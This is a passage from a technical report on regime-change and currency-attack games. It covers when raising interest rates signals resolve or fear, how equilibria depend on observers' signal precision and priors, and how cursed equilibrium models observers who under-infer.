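Several equilibria can also arise without a policy signal, as in Lukyanov and Yosifov's game of hidden defence. In their example, traders attack on signals below −0.94, −0.56 or −0.41, depending on the equilibrium. At the lowest cutoff they expect a good deal of hidden defence, and at the highest they expect none. Each expectation is correct given how the traders behave. The example needs carefully chosen numbers, including a cost of attacking of 0.919, and Lukyanov and Yosifov do not present them as estimates for any real market. In the game with a visible policy, by contrast, the inactive-policy and active-policy equilibria exist side by side for ordinary values of r and σ.

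### Are the beliefs arbitrary?

The inactive-policy equilibrium depends on what observers would believe if they saw r = 0.8, which they never do. Game theorists distrust results of this kind because almost any behaviour can be an equilibrium if players may believe anything about events that do not happen.

The intuitive criterion rules out the crude approach of supporting the equilibrium by having observers believe that only doomed policymakers, those with θ below 0, ever raise r. A doomed policymaker can only lose by giving up 0.045 to raise r, whereas others could gain if observers responded by staying at home. With noisy signals, these others are the policymakers with θ between 0.045 and 1.41.

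But this range extends on both sides of 0.5, the value of θ below which the regime falls in the inactive-policy equilibrium. An observer with a signal of 0.4 may therefore attribute the rise to a policymaker with θ between 0.045 and 0.5, who badly needed it, and continue to attack. He can use the criterion to work out which policymakers might have raised r, but not which of them probably did. The active-policy equilibrium satisfies the criterion for the same reason. If a policymaker there raised r only to 0.7, observers could attribute this to someone too weak to survive an attack, and respond as if r had not risen.

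Angeletos and colleagues also changed the game so that fewer moves, and finally none, could come as a surprise. In one version each observer sees r with a small error of his own, say at most 0.01 either way. If policymakers only ever choose 0.5 or 0.8, an observer who reads 0.793 still knows that r is 0.8. Setting r at 0.799 instead would save a policymaker 0.0003, but 5 per cent of observers would then read a value below 0.79, which a true 0.8 could not have produced, and would go back to attacking on any signal below 0.955. Even the strongest policymaker who raises r, with θ = 1.865, would suffer about 0.002 of extra damage. So policymakers who raise r keep to 0.8, and both kinds of equilibrium survive.

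In the other version, the errors have no upper limit, and with some probability an observer's reading is unrelated to r. Any reading is then possible under any policy, so observers can never be sure that a policymaker has done something unexpected, and Bayes' rule determines every belief. A rise in r no longer stops all attacks, because some observers have such low signals of θ that they attack whatever they read. Yet if the errors in reading r are small, the game still has an equilibrium in which no policymaker raises r and others in which policymakers of intermediate strength do. An observer who reads a high r thinks that θ is probably intermediate and that others have probably read high values too, and he holds back if he expects them to hold back.

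This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrary beliefs, though it comes from an example. The proof assumes a particular distribution of errors and a linear cost, both chosen to keep the calculations manageable. Angeletos and Pavan later wrote that they suspected richer changes to what observers know might leave a single equilibrium. They also expected different changes to leave different equilibria, so an economist who doesn't know exactly what speculators know would be no better able to predict what they will do.

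### What holds in every equilibrium

An economist who studies past currency crises can sometimes find out how strong a central bank was, but probably not which equilibrium the speculators were playing. Angeletos and Pavan therefore looked for predictions that hold in every equilibrium, and that still hold if people switch between equilibria for reasons nobody can observe. Their method resembles the step-by-step elimination that gives a single outcome when r is fixed. Here it rules out a great deal but leaves more than one equilibrium possible.

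A stronger regime is never more likely to fall than a weaker one, whatever mixture of equilibria speculators play. Suppose that they play the inactive-policy equilibrium half the time and the active one with r₁ = 0.8 the other half. A regime with θ = 0.03 always falls, one with θ = 0.3 falls half the time, and one with θ = 0.6 never falls. The economist would see some regimes fall and others of equal strength survive, and would not need to attribute this to errors in her data.

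Only policymakers of intermediate strength raise r. For the weakest, raising r is not worth the cost, as before. If errors in the signals of θ have no limit, however, there are also equilibria in which every policymaker above 0.045 raises r, however strong she is, because observers would otherwise attack her even on the most favourable signals. Angeletos and Pavan consider these equilibria implausible and exclude them by assuming that a rise is never worth its cost to a sufficiently strong policymaker. They also point out that the equilibria break down if there is even a slight chance that some very strong policymakers cannot raise r. The problem does not arise with the uniform errors used here, since an observer whose signal is above 1 + σ knows that no attack can succeed.

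As observers' signals become more precise, fewer policymakers raise r, until almost none do. For r₁ = 0.8, the formulas above imply that the policymakers who raise r occupy a range of width 1.82σ, which is 1.82 when σ is 1, 0.455 when σ is 0.25 and 0.018 when σ is 0.01. The collapse threshold stays at 0.045 throughout, so more precise signals don't change which regimes fall unless they also change which equilibrium people play.

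At σ = 0.01, the option of raising r can therefore protect a regime that never uses it. In the active-policy equilibrium, a policymaker with θ = 0.3 leaves r at 0.5 and nobody attacks her. Observers can tell from their signals that her θ is well above 0.045. They know she could have stopped an attack by raising r, so they take her inaction to mean that she doesn't expect one. In the inactive-policy equilibrium she also leaves r at 0.5, but everybody attacks her. An economist with only a record of interest rates could hardly distinguish the two equilibria, since nearly every central bank leaves its rate alone in both. Yet regimes with θ between 0.045 and 0.5 survive only in the active-policy equilibrium.

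These predictions depend on observers having some private error. If everybody knew θ exactly, nearly anything could happen for θ between 0 and 1. A regime with θ = 0.9 might fall while one with θ = 0.1 survived, and a policymaker with θ = 0.4 might set r anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Even very small private errors rule out most of these outcomes, though they no longer leave only one equilibrium.

The game predicts that a policymaker who raises r always keeps her regime, which fits the record less well than its other predictions. Sweden's 1992 defence, for example, eventually failed. Such a failure cannot happen in the game because the policymaker knows exactly how many people will attack and nothing changes after she acts. Angeletos and Pavan suggest adding a chance that the regime falls for some outside reason, such as a sudden turn in the economy after the policy is in place. Some defences then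 fail, and the other predictions still hold as long as this chance is too small to make observers attack by itself.

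## Whether a harsher policy helps once observers draw inferences

Every raised level r₁ between 0.5 and 1 supports its own active-policy equilibrium, so observers who hold back when r reaches 0.8 might instead have held back only at 0.9. Lukyanov found that whether the policymaker is better off when observers expect the harsher policy depends on how precise the observers' private signals are. If σ is greater than (1 − r₀)/(2r₀), a higher r₁ hurts the policymakers who raise r and helps some stronger ones who leave it unchanged. If σ is smaller, a higher r₁ helps nobody. For r₀ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5, so the noisy signals (σ = 1) are above it and the precise ones (σ = 0.25) are below.

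### The strongest policymaker who faces an attack

A policymaker who raises r in both equilibria faces no attack in either. Raising r lowers her payoff by 0.045 when r₁ is 0.8 and by 0.08 when r₁ is 0.9, so she is 0.035 worse off in the harsher equilibrium.

A policymaker with θ above θ₂ leaves r at r₀, pays nothing and puts up with a small attack. The harsher equilibrium helps her only if it makes that attack smaller. Observers who see r₀ attack if their signals are below x′, and no signal is more than σ below θ. Some of them therefore attack her unless θ is at least x′ + σ. Call this value θ₃. Substituting the earlier formulas for x′ and θ₂ gives

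θ₃ = 2σ + [1 − 2σr₀/(1 − r₀)] · ½(r₁ − r₀)².

The share of observers who attack her is (θ₃ − θ)/2σ, so the attack shrinks if θ₃ falls. Because the last factor in the formula grows with r₁, θ₃ falls as r₁ rises if the square bracket is negative. The bracket is negative when σ is greater than (1 − r₀)/(2r₀), which is Lukyanov's condition.

In the example, raising r₁ from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers θ₃ from 1.955 to 1.92 when signals are noisy, but raises it from 0.5225 to 0.54 when they are precise. All figures in this comparison are original calculations from Lukyanov's formulas. The table shows how the change affects policymakers of different strengths in the noisy case.

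| Strength θ | If r₁ = 0.8 | Payoff | If r₁ = 0.9 | Payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Raises r | 0.015 | Regime falls | 0 | −0.015 |
| 0.3 | Raises r | 0.255 | Raises r | 0.22 | −0.035 |
| 1.2 | Raises r | 1.155 | Raises r | 1.12 | −0.035 |
| 1.8 | Raises r | 1.755 | Accepts a 6% attack | 1.74 | −0.015 |
| 1.85 | Raises r | 1.805 | Accepts a 3.5% attack | 1.815 | +0.01 |
| 1.9 | Accepts a 2.75% attack | 1.8725 | Accepts a 1% attack | 1.89 | +0.0175 |
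| 2.0 | No attack | 2.0 | No attack | 2.0 | 0 |

The policymakers who gain have θ between 1.83 and 1.955. They gain because a smaller attack does less damage. Their regimes would survive in any case, since even an attack by every observer cannot bring down a regime with θ above 1.

Lukyanov summarises the noisy case by saying that a harsher policy helps strong policymakers and hurts weak ones. In this example, though, the "weak" group extends up to θ = 1.83 and includes many policymakers whom no attack could topple. If every θ is equally likely, the losses total nearly 40 times the gains. Raising r₁ slightly above 0.9 produces gains less than a tenth as large as the losses, however large the signal noise σ is.

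When signals are precise, policymakers with θ between 0.08 and 0.5 pay the extra 0.035, and those just above 0.5 face a larger attack. At θ = 0.51, the share of observers attacking rises from 2.5 to 6 per cent.

### Why inaction becomes more or less reassuring

An observer who sees that r is still 0.5 knows that the policymaker is either too weak to find a rise worthwhile or strong enough not to need one. When a rise costs more, both groups grow. Policymakers with θ between 0.045 and 0.08 give up on saving their regimes, which makes inaction a worse sign. Some strong policymakers also tolerate a small attack instead of raising r to prevent it, which has the opposite effect.

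The noise σ determines which group grows more. Suppose for now that observers keep the same cutoff. The weak group grows by 0.035, the increase in cost, whatever σ is. The strong group grows by 2σ times as much, because the attack shrinks by 1/(2σ) for each unit of θ. When signals are noisy, the attack shrinks slowly, so a wide range of strong policymakers are close to indifferent about incurring the cost, and a small increase in it changes many of their decisions. The strong group then grows by 0.07, compared with only 0.0175 when signals are precise.

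When r₁ is 0.8, the observer whose signal is exactly at the cutoff thinks collapse and survival equally likely. Raising r₁ to 0.9 lowers his estimate of the chance of collapse to 44 per cent in the noisy case, so he stops attacking. In the precise case, it raises his estimate to 59 per cent, and observers with slightly higher signals start to attack as well. After the policymakers and the other observers adjust to each other, the cutoff falls from 0.955 to 0.92 in the noisy case and rises from about 0.27 to 0.29 in the precise case.

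This reasoning also explains why r₀ appears in Lukyanov's condition. If an observer has little to lose by attacking, he attacks even when he thinks collapse fairly unlikely, so a few more weak policymakers among those who do nothing are enough to alarm him. At r₀ = 0.2, inaction becomes more reassuring only if σ is above 2, whereas at r₀ = 0.8, σ need only be above 0.125.

### What the strong policymakers recover

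The policymakers who gain from the harsher equilibrium do so only relative to the milder one, not relative to the inactive-policy equilibrium with noisy signals, where no policymaker with θ above 1.5 faces any attack. A policymaker with θ = 1.9 has a payoff of 1.9 in the inactive-policy equilibrium, 1.8725 in the active-policy equilibrium with r₁ = 0.8, and 1.89 in the one with r₁ = 0.9. She does better with r₁ = 0.9 than with r₁ = 0.8 because observers expect fewer policymakers to raise r, so her inaction makes them less suspicious.

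Her payoff does not rise steadily with r₁. At r₁ = 0.6, she would raise r herself, at a cost of only 0.005, and get a payoff of 1.895. As r₁ increases from there, her payoff falls until r₁ reaches about 0.76, where she stops raising r. It then rises, returning to 1.9 when r₁ is about 0.95.

Angeletos and Pavan (2013) proved a more general result about such losses by comparing each active-policy equilibrium with a game in which r is fixed at r₀. Policymakers whose regimes would fall in the fixed-r game are never made worse off by the option to raise r. Some stronger policymakers may be worse off, but not if signals are precise enough. In the noisy example with r₁ = 0.8, those with θ between 1.41 and 1.955 are worse off. Lukyanov suggests that a policymaker might do better not to know θ, since her choice of policy would then reveal nothing about it.

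Angeletos and Pavan also note that the active-policy equilibrium with the highest possible r₁ has the same outcome as the inactive one. In Lukyanov's formulas, this happens when the cost of raising r reaches 0.5. The cost stays below 0.125 in the example, but each increase in r₁ moves the outcome closer to the inactive one.

Lukyanov's condition can therefore be read as comparing the two ends of this range. In the mildest active-policy equilibria, where r₁ is barely above r₀, attacks reach policymakers with θ up to about 2σ. In the inactive-policy equilibrium, they reach up to (1 + 2σ)(1 − r₀). With noisy signals these limits are 2 and 1.5, so moving towards the inactive equilibrium spares some strong policymakers an attack. With precise signals they are 0.5 and 0.75, so the same move exposes more of them to attack.

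### A harsher policy and more collapses

A higher r saves more regimes when observers are naive, but across active-policy equilibria a higher r₁ saves fewer. The table compares the collapse thresholds. In the middle column, a policymaker facing naive observers takes the measure only if it is worthwhile given the attack that remains. This column assumes noisy signals and a choice between only r₀ and r₁.

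| Raised level | Naive observers, r imposed | Naive observers, policymaker chooses | Active-policy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

In an active-policy equilibrium, a rise to the level observers expect stops every attack, whether that level is 0.6 or 0.9. The level matters only because it determines which policymakers find the rise worthwhile, and fewer do when the rise is larger and so more burdensome. Regimes with θ between 0.045 and 0.08 survive if observers expect 0.8 and fall if they expect 0.9.

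The reversal is in how the threshold changes with r, not in its level. At every r in the table, more regimes survive in the active-policy equilibrium than with naive observers, but if the policymaker chooses, the advantage shrinks from about 0.40 at r = 0.6 to 0.07 at r = 0.9.

Angeletos and Pavan found the same relation in their wider class of games. They describe a higher r₁ as more "aggressive" market expectations, because speculators demand a costlier defence before they hold back. Economists cannot observe these expectations directly, so the prediction is hard to test. Angeletos and Pavan suggest instead using the relation to estimate from past crises which equilibrium speculators were playing.

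The precision of signals affects who gains from a higher r₁, but not these active-policy thresholds. It can matter more in other games. Iachan and Nenov (2015), in *Information quality and crises in regime-change games*, study a general regime-change game with a single equilibrium. They find that less precise information makes collapse more likely when the payoff from a successful attack varies more with the fundamentals than the payoff from a failed one does. In Lukyanov's game, neither payoff varies with θ.

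### Comparing equilibria is different from choosing a policy

A policymaker cannot move from one equilibrium to another by changing her policy, so she cannot use Lukyanov's result to decide how far to raise r. Suppose θ is 0.3 and observers expect a rise to 0.8. If she raises r to 0.9 instead, she lowers her payoff by an extra 0.035 to prevent an attack that 0.8 would have prevented. If observers expect 0.9 and she stops at 0.8, they treat the rise as if it had not happened. With noisy signals, 81 per cent of them attack, the regime falls, and the rise has also reduced her payoff by 0.045. In both cases her best choice is the level that observers expect.

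The strong policymakers who gain from a higher r₁ do not raise r. A policymaker with θ = 1.9 benefits from the harsher equilibrium because it changes what observers expect weaker policymakers to do. She could not produce this benefit by raising r herself.

In discussing the result, Lukyanov also warns that observers may take a very harsh policy as a "signal of fear" and attack harder. His proposition does not depend on this reaction, because nobody attacks after the expected rise, and the policymakers who raise r lose only through its cost.

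### How much depends on the assumptions

The quadratic form of the cost matters least, because any cost that starts at zero and rises with r gives the same critical σ. A different cost function would change which r₁ corresponds to a collapse threshold of 0.045 or 0.08.

The uniform errors matter more. Angeletos and colleagues allow errors of any distribution, and their formulas give the cutoff as

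x′ = c(r₁) + σΨ⁻¹(1 − r₀c(r₁)/(1 − r₀)),

where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the value that an error, measured in units of σ, stays below with probability p. The first term rises with the cost and the second falls, as the weak and strong groups both grow. With uniform errors the second term falls at a constant rate, which is why a single critical σ applies to every r₁.

If errors follow a bell curve, the second term falls very steeply when the cost is small, so some increases in r₁ help strong policymakers even if signals are very precise. For example, if r₀ is 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the cutoff falls until r₁ reaches about 0.70 and then rises. For the change from 0.8 to 0.9, the critical standard deviation is about 0.12, compared with 0.29 for uniform errors. Lukyanov's claim that a higher r₁ helps nobody when signals are precise therefore depends partly on the uniform distribution.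 His result for noisy signals holds up better, because every increase in r₁ up to 1 helps the strong policymakers who leave r alone when the standard deviation is above about 0.21.

The noisy case depends more heavily on the flat prior, the assumption that observers start out thinking every θ is equally likely. Angeletos and Pavan use a flat prior for convenience and say that their results extend to other smooth priors if the private errors are small enough. But with uniform errors, the strong policymakers gain only if the errors are large. An observer with noisy signals who sees no rise has to weigh regimes near 0.045 against regimes near 1.865, and he can't tell from his own signal which kind he faces. If he knows from experience that the weak kind is more than twice as common, a small increase in r₁ above 0.8 makes inaction more alarming to him, and the gain to strong policymakers disappears.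 In general, the critical σ has to be multiplied by the ratio of the two prior densities.

Lukyanov and Yosifov did use bell-shaped errors and a prior that is only nearly flat, with a variance of 1,000. But their defender acts in secret, so their results do not show whether the welfare result for a visible policy would hold under the same changes.

The reversal in the collapse threshold does not require any of these three assumptions. As long as the active-policy equilibria exist, the weakest policymaker who raises r is the one for whom saving the regime is only just worth the cost, whatever the errors or the prior.

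The gains to strong policymakers also require that a failed attack does damage. It does in the currency game, because a central bank may spend reserves fighting off speculators. But Angeletos and Pavan's framework also covers a politician who cares only about staying in power. She would gain nothing from shrinking an attack that would fail anyway, so a higher r₁ would not help her, no matter how noisy the signals were.

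## When a strong measure is read as a sign of weakness

A government that fills the streets with police may convince citizens that it expects to fall, and so bring out protesters who would otherwise have stayed at home. Lukyanov gives this example when warning about a "signal of fear". Angeletos and colleagues begin with a similar worry about central banks. A costly defence may show that the bank is anxious and make speculators surer that a joint attack would succeed.

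1. The policymaker knows more about θ than observers do.
2. Weaker policymakers have more reason to raise r.
3. Observers know this, so they lower their estimates of θ when r rises.
4. Observers who think the regime is weaker are more likely to attack it.

If all four hold, the informational effect of raising r increases attacks. The measure backfires if this increase is larger than the direct effect.

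### Testing the premises

Central banks usually know more than speculators. Drazen notes that published figures misstate the reserves a bank can use to defend its currency. If speculators could count the reserves themselves, they would learn nothing new about reserves from a rise in interest rates, though they might still learn how committed the bank was.

A weaker policymaker has more reason to act only if her regime would survive an attack. If it would fall, the weaker she is, the less she has to save. Suppose signals are noisy (σ = 1) and observers attack if their signals are below 0.5. Stopping the attack is worth θ to a policymaker whose regime would otherwise fall, and the damage A to one whose regime would survive. The benefit is therefore 0.1 when θ is 0.1, rises to 0.5 when θ is 0.5, and falls to 0.1 when θ is 1.3. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime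 Change games*, found something similar for propaganda. Citizens in their model take what they hear at face value, yet a regime close to collapse does not spend resources on misleading them.

When r rises, some observers who understand this lower their estimates of θ and others raise them. In the active-policy equilibrium with r₁ = 0.8, policymakers with θ between 0.045 and 1.865 raise r. An observer whose signal is 1.5 lowers his estimate from 1.5 to about 1.18, because he can now rule out the strongest regimes. An observer whose signal is 0.3 raises his estimate to about 0.67, because he can rule out those too weak to survive.

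An observer who lowers his estimate of θ may still choose not to attack. When signals are precise (σ = 0.25), only policymakers with θ between 0.045 and 0.5 raise r to 0.8. An observer whose signal is 0.6 therefore lowers his estimate to 0.425 when he sees the rise, and believes that fewer than half of the observers could bring the regime down. He still doesn't attack, because he also infers from the rise that the policymaker expects to survive.

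### Lukyanov's warning and his equilibria

Lukyanov expects observers to read a very harsh policy as a sign of fear if the regime's strength, θ, is only moderate, and to find it reassuring if the regime is strong. Neither reaction appears in the equilibria he analyses. In those equilibria, policymakers of moderate strength raise r and face no attack, while the strong ones who gain from a higher r₁ leave r unchanged.

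Lukyanov also cites Peter Lorentzen's 2013 article on protest under authoritarian rule as evidence that heavier security can fuel dissent. If it does, that supports Lukyanov's warning but not his theorem, in which the only harm a harsher policy does to the policymakers who raise r is its cost.

A rise in r also signals confidence in every equilibrium of the wider class of games that Angeletos and Pavan studied, so changing the formulas would not be enough to make it a signal of fear. Their proof assumes, among other things, that a policymaker who falls does not care how large the attack was. They defend this by pointing out that an overthrown dictator may well be dead. The assumption is less convincing for a central bank, which might raise interest rates a week before an inevitable devaluation to lose fewer reserves. Speculators who suspected this could not treat the rise as proof that the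 peg would survive.

### Reactions to a policy that nobody expected

In the standard game, observers can read a policy as a sign of fear if no policymaker was expected to choose it. Angeletos and colleagues describe a version of the inactive-policy equilibrium in which observers conclude from any rise in r that θ is below 1. Everyone whose signal is below 1 + σ then attacks.

Suppose a policymaker has θ = 0.7 and signals are noisy. If she leaves r at 0.5, 40 per cent of observers attack and her regime survives. If she raises r to 0.8, every observer has a signal below 2, so they all attack and the regime falls.

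In a similar version of the active-policy equilibria, observers hold back at exactly the level they expect and attack at any other raised level. If they expect 0.8 and a policymaker chooses 0.9 to be safe, they all attack. This is the closest the game comes to Lukyanov's description of a policy so harsh that it looks like fear. The intuitive criterion does not rule it out. No policymaker could gain by choosing 0.9 when 0.8 already stops every attack, so observers may believe anything about one who does.

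These reactions are possible, but the theory gives no particular reason to expect them. A policymaker who foresees them will not provoke them, so they never occur in equilibrium. Angeletos and colleagues mention them briefly and base their main results on milder reactions, which also arise when observers observe r with error.

### When only weak policymakers raise r

In one variant of Angeletos and colleagues' game, all policymakers value survival equally and, like a politician who cares only about staying in power, do not mind an attack that fails. A policymaker therefore raises r only if her regime would otherwise fall and raising r could save it.

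The figures below are this report's own calculations, based on their example. Suppose survival is worth 1 to every policymaker, r₀ is 0.5, and observers expect a rise to 0.8. When signals are noisy, policymakers with θ between 0 and 0.4 raise r and stronger ones do not. Observers who see r = 0.8 therefore know that the regime is weak and that an attack by 40 per cent of them would be enough to topple it. They still do not attack, because only a policymaker who expected to survive would have raised r.

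The stronger policymakers benefit when weak policymakers who can be saved raise r. Observers who see r left at 0.5 are then less suspicious and attack only if their signals are below 0.2, instead of 0.5. A regime with θ = 0.45, which would collapse in the inactive-policy equilibrium, therefore survives without raising r.

Angeletos and colleagues found the same pattern when the weakest countries suffer most from a collapse of their currency or banks. A rise in r can therefore be a reliable sign of weakness and still deter attacks. If raising r does less harm to stronger policymakers, however, those who raise it may fall into several separate ranges of θ.

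### A defence that may fail

Drazen's model can produce a signal of fear in equilibrium because it differs from the standard game in two ways. The central bank can defend its peg by borrowing foreign currency and selling it to speculators, instead of raising interest rates, and either defence may fail after the bank has chosen it. Borrowing is cheap if the peg survives, since the money flows back and the bank can repay the loan. If the peg falls, the bank has to repay in a currency that has become more expensive.

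Suppose a central bank loses 1 if it defends its peg by borrowing and succeeds, 6 if it borrows and fails, and 2 if it raises interest rates, whether or not the peg holds. If the peg fails with probability q, the expected loss from borrowing is 1 + 5q, so the bank raises interest rates when q is above 20 per cent. These figures leave out the loss from the devaluation itself, which is the same under both defences and does not affect the choice. Banks with few reserves face a higher q, so they raise interest rates, while banks with ample reserves borrow.

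A rise in interest rates is then good news about the bank's commitment, since it has chosen to defend the peg, but bad news about its reserves. Suppose speculators think that q is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 per cent, and that a bank's commitment is unrelated to its reserves. After a rise in rates, they put the chance of devaluation at 35 per cent. If they had previously thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the bank would not defend the peg at all, their earlier estimate was 47.5 per cent, so the rise reassures them. If they had put that chance at only 10 per cent, their earlier estimate was 32.5 per cent, so the rise alarms them. The example is only illustrative, but it suggests that raising rates is riskier for a bank with a reputation for commitment than for one whose commitment is in doubt.

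How speculators read a rate rise also depends on what they cannot see. Drazen argues that if they know the bank's reserves but not the government's debts, a rate rise is a sign of strength, because high rates do more harm to a heavily indebted government. A rate rise may also signal strength and weakness at once. Drazen and Hubrich (2006), in *A Simple Test of the Effect of Interest Rate Defense*, found that higher overnight rates strengthen a currency at first but create an expectation that it will fall a year or more ahead.

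Angeletos and Pavan's results allow for outside causes of failure only if these are too unlikely to justify an attack by themselves. At r = 0.8, their probability must be below 80 per cent. The limit may be much lower in currency markets, since a night's interest usually costs a speculator far less than he would gain from a devaluation.

### A policymaker who wrongly assumes that her observers are naive

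A policymaker may also provoke fear because she does not realise that observers are drawing inferences. Lukyanov raises this possibility but does not work it out, so the calculations here are original. With noisy signals, the best policy against naive observers is r = 1 − θ/3 for θ between about 0.11 and 1.5. If the policymaker follows this formula and sophisticated observers know that she does, they do not need to know what the policy costs her, because the cost does not appear in the formula.

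When sophisticated observers see r = 0.8, they can calculate that θ is exactly 0.6. This makes θ common knowledge, so a full attack and no attack are both self-fulfilling again. Each observer gains 0.2 if they all attack, but one who attacks alone loses 0.8.

| Strength θ | Policy she sets | Her payoff if nobody attacks | Her payoff if everybody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.22 | −0.08 |
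| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.555 | −0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.195 | No such attack |

The policymaker expects the payoffs in the third column. She is right at θ = 1.2, because the regime can withstand an attack by everyone and observers know it. Milder measures, with r between 0.5 and two-thirds, are safe because they reveal a strength above 1 and end the attack, while any r above two-thirds reveals a strength below 1 and leaves the regime exposed. With precise signals, the formula becomes r = 1 − θ/1.5. She then raises r only if θ is below 0.75, so every increase leaves the regime exposed.

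The harshest policies also bring observers closest to attacking. Suppose an observer has no idea what the others will do and considers every share of attackers equally likely. At r = 0.7, he knows an attack needs 90 per cent of the crowd to succeed, so he gives it a 10 per cent chance, far below the 70 per cent he would need to join. At r = 0.9, an attack needs only 30 per cent of the crowd, so he gives it a 70 per cent chance, still below the 90 per cent he would need. He stays at home in both cases, but a smaller push would change his mind at r = 0.9. A full attack probably requires such a push, for example a call to protest that everybody hears.

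If observers don't know that the policymaker is mistaken, they interpret her policy according to whichever equilibrium they are playing. If they expect a rise to 0.8 but she sets 0.7 because her θ is 0.9, they respond as if she had done nothing. About 53 per cent of them attack, and her payoff is 0.35 instead of the 0.88 she expected.

### Why the formula cannot last

A policymaker who understood how observers were interpreting r would stop following the formula. Suppose observers attack whenever they infer from r that her strength θ is below 1. With θ = 0.6, she would set r = 0.8 under the formula and lose her regime. If she set r = 0.66 instead, observers would infer θ = 1.02 and not attack. Her cost would also fall from 0.045 to 0.013.

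Of her observers, 21 per cent would know that she was imitating a stronger policymaker, because their signals are below 0.02, which would be impossible if θ were really 1.02. Even if all of these observers attacked, she would keep her regime and have a payoff of 0.38. Once weak policymakers imitate strong ones in this way, r = 0.66 no longer proves that θ is above 1.

If observers instead stay at home whatever strength r reveals, she has less reason to pretend. Setting r = 0.7 would save her only 0.025, and the 15 per cent of observers whose signals showed that she was pretending could do more damage than that. But this protection exists only because uniform errors are bounded. If the errors followed a bell curve, any signal would be possible. Observers with low signals would have to attribute them to chance, so nobody could catch her, and every policymaker would copy a stronger one.

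With uniform errors, the formula also fails at the top of its range. Under the formula, a policymaker with θ = 1.6 leaves r at 0.5. Observers then cannot be sure whether she is very strong or doomed, and about 10 per cent of them attack. She could prevent this by raising r to 0.51, and would lose almost nothing by doing so.

A policymaker who still thinks her observers are naive will not make any of these changes, since she does not believe that they infer anything from r. The formula can therefore hold for as long as she is mistaken, and observers who use it will calculate θ correctly.

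### Conditions for resolve, fear or no signal

A measure signals resolve if it is costly, if the policymaker can foresee whether it will work, and if she would not take it when she expected to fall. If raising r cost nothing, a policymaker who expected to fall might raise it too, so observers could not conclude that she expected to survive. Observers must also recognise the measure as the one a surviving policymaker would take. Otherwise they may ignore it, as in the inactive-policy equilibrium.

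Observers can reasonably interpret a strong measure as a sign of fear when a policymaker might take it even though she is likely to fall, or when stronger policymakers would have used a less burdensome one. They may also infer fear from a measure that none of them expected, although ignoring it would be equally consistent with the theory. If a policymaker sets r as though nobody were drawing inferences, observers can read her weakness directly from the level she chooses.

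A measure signals nothing about θ if the policymaker fixed it before learning θ, if someone else imposed it for unrelated reasons, if every type would have chosen it, or if observers cannot see it before they act. In Lukyanov and Yosifov's example of a hidden defence, the investor steps in only if he sees more than a 71 per cent chance that his help will decide whether the peg survives. In the equilibrium where traders are least aggressive, he does so when his own signal is between about −0.49 and −0.13. Traders cannot see whether he has stepped in, so his decision does not change how they behave.

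## Between the extremes: observers who infer too little

Many real speculators are probably neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated. They realise that a central bank had reasons for raising its interest rate, but they do not think those reasons through, so they adjust their beliefs less than they should. Economists call this tendency cursedness and measure it by a number, χ, which runs from 0 for someone who draws every inference he should to 1 for someone who draws none.

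### A buyer who forgets what the seller knows

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. The company that wins an oil field is often the one that most overestimated the oil, and it would have bid less if it had considered why its rivals bid so little. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) builds a general theory of this mistake and illustrates it with the sale of a used car for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which it is. The buyer and seller announce at the same time whether they want to trade.

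A seller with a good car will refuse $1,000, so any car the buyer can get at that price is a lemon. A fully cursed buyer knows that sellers agree to trade half the time but thinks they do so regardless of the car's quality. He therefore expects a car worth $1,500 on average. A partly cursed buyer gives this mistaken view a weight of χ and the correct view 1 − χ. He values the car at $1,500 × χ and buys the lemon if χ is above two-thirds.

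Eyster and Rabin suggest that people may be right about how often others act but wrong about why because they learn from records of past behaviour that omit what the actors knew. For example, a new bidder can look up old bids without learning what the oil fields turned out to be worth. This explanation fits currency attacks less well, because everyone can see whether a peg survived after a central bank raised interest rates. Speculators with long memories could learn what a rise usually means without working out the bank's motives.

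Cursed observers can destroy a signal, since nobody will send a costly signal that doesn't change beliefs. But Eyster and Rabin show that partial cursedness can also make a signal informative. Suppose a sender is equally likely to be good or bad, and her reward is the probability receivers assign to her being good. A signal costs a good sender 0.3 and a bad one 0.6. If receivers were fully rational and only good senders used the signal, using it would raise the reward from 0 to 1, so bad senders would use it too. If χ, the degree of cursedness, is 0.5, the signal raises the reward only from 0.25 to 0.75. This gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost to a good sender but not to a bad one, so only good senders use the signal. With these illustrative costs, the signal separates good senders from bad ones when χ is between 0.4 and 0.7.

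### Updating too little after each act

Eyster and Rabin's theory treats a game played in steps as if everyone chose a complete plan at the start. Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2023), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, extended it to games in which players see each other's acts and revise their beliefs as they go. After each act, a player's new belief about another player's type is

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief,

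where the Bayesian belief is the one he would reach by applying Bayes' rule correctly to his old belief.

Suppose a regime is either weak, and will fall whatever observers do, or strong, and will survive whatever they do. Observers initially put the chance that it is weak at 75 per cent. Strong policymakers raise r from 0.5 to 0.7 nine times in ten, and weak ones do so one time in ten. Out of 100 policymakers, an average of 22.5 strong ones and 7.5 weak ones raise r, so a sophisticated observer who sees a rise puts the chance of weakness at 25 per cent.

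| Observer | Chance of weakness after a rise to 0.7 | Attacks? | Chance of weakness if r stays at 0.5 | Attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ = 0 | 25% | No | 96% | Yes |
| χ = 0.5 | 50% | No | 86% | Yes |
| χ = 1 | 75% | Yes | 75% | Yes |

The higher cost alone deters nobody here, because a naive observer is 75 per cent sure of collapse and needs to be only 70 per cent sure to act. A little inference is enough to change this, so the rise deters everyone whose χ is below 0.9.

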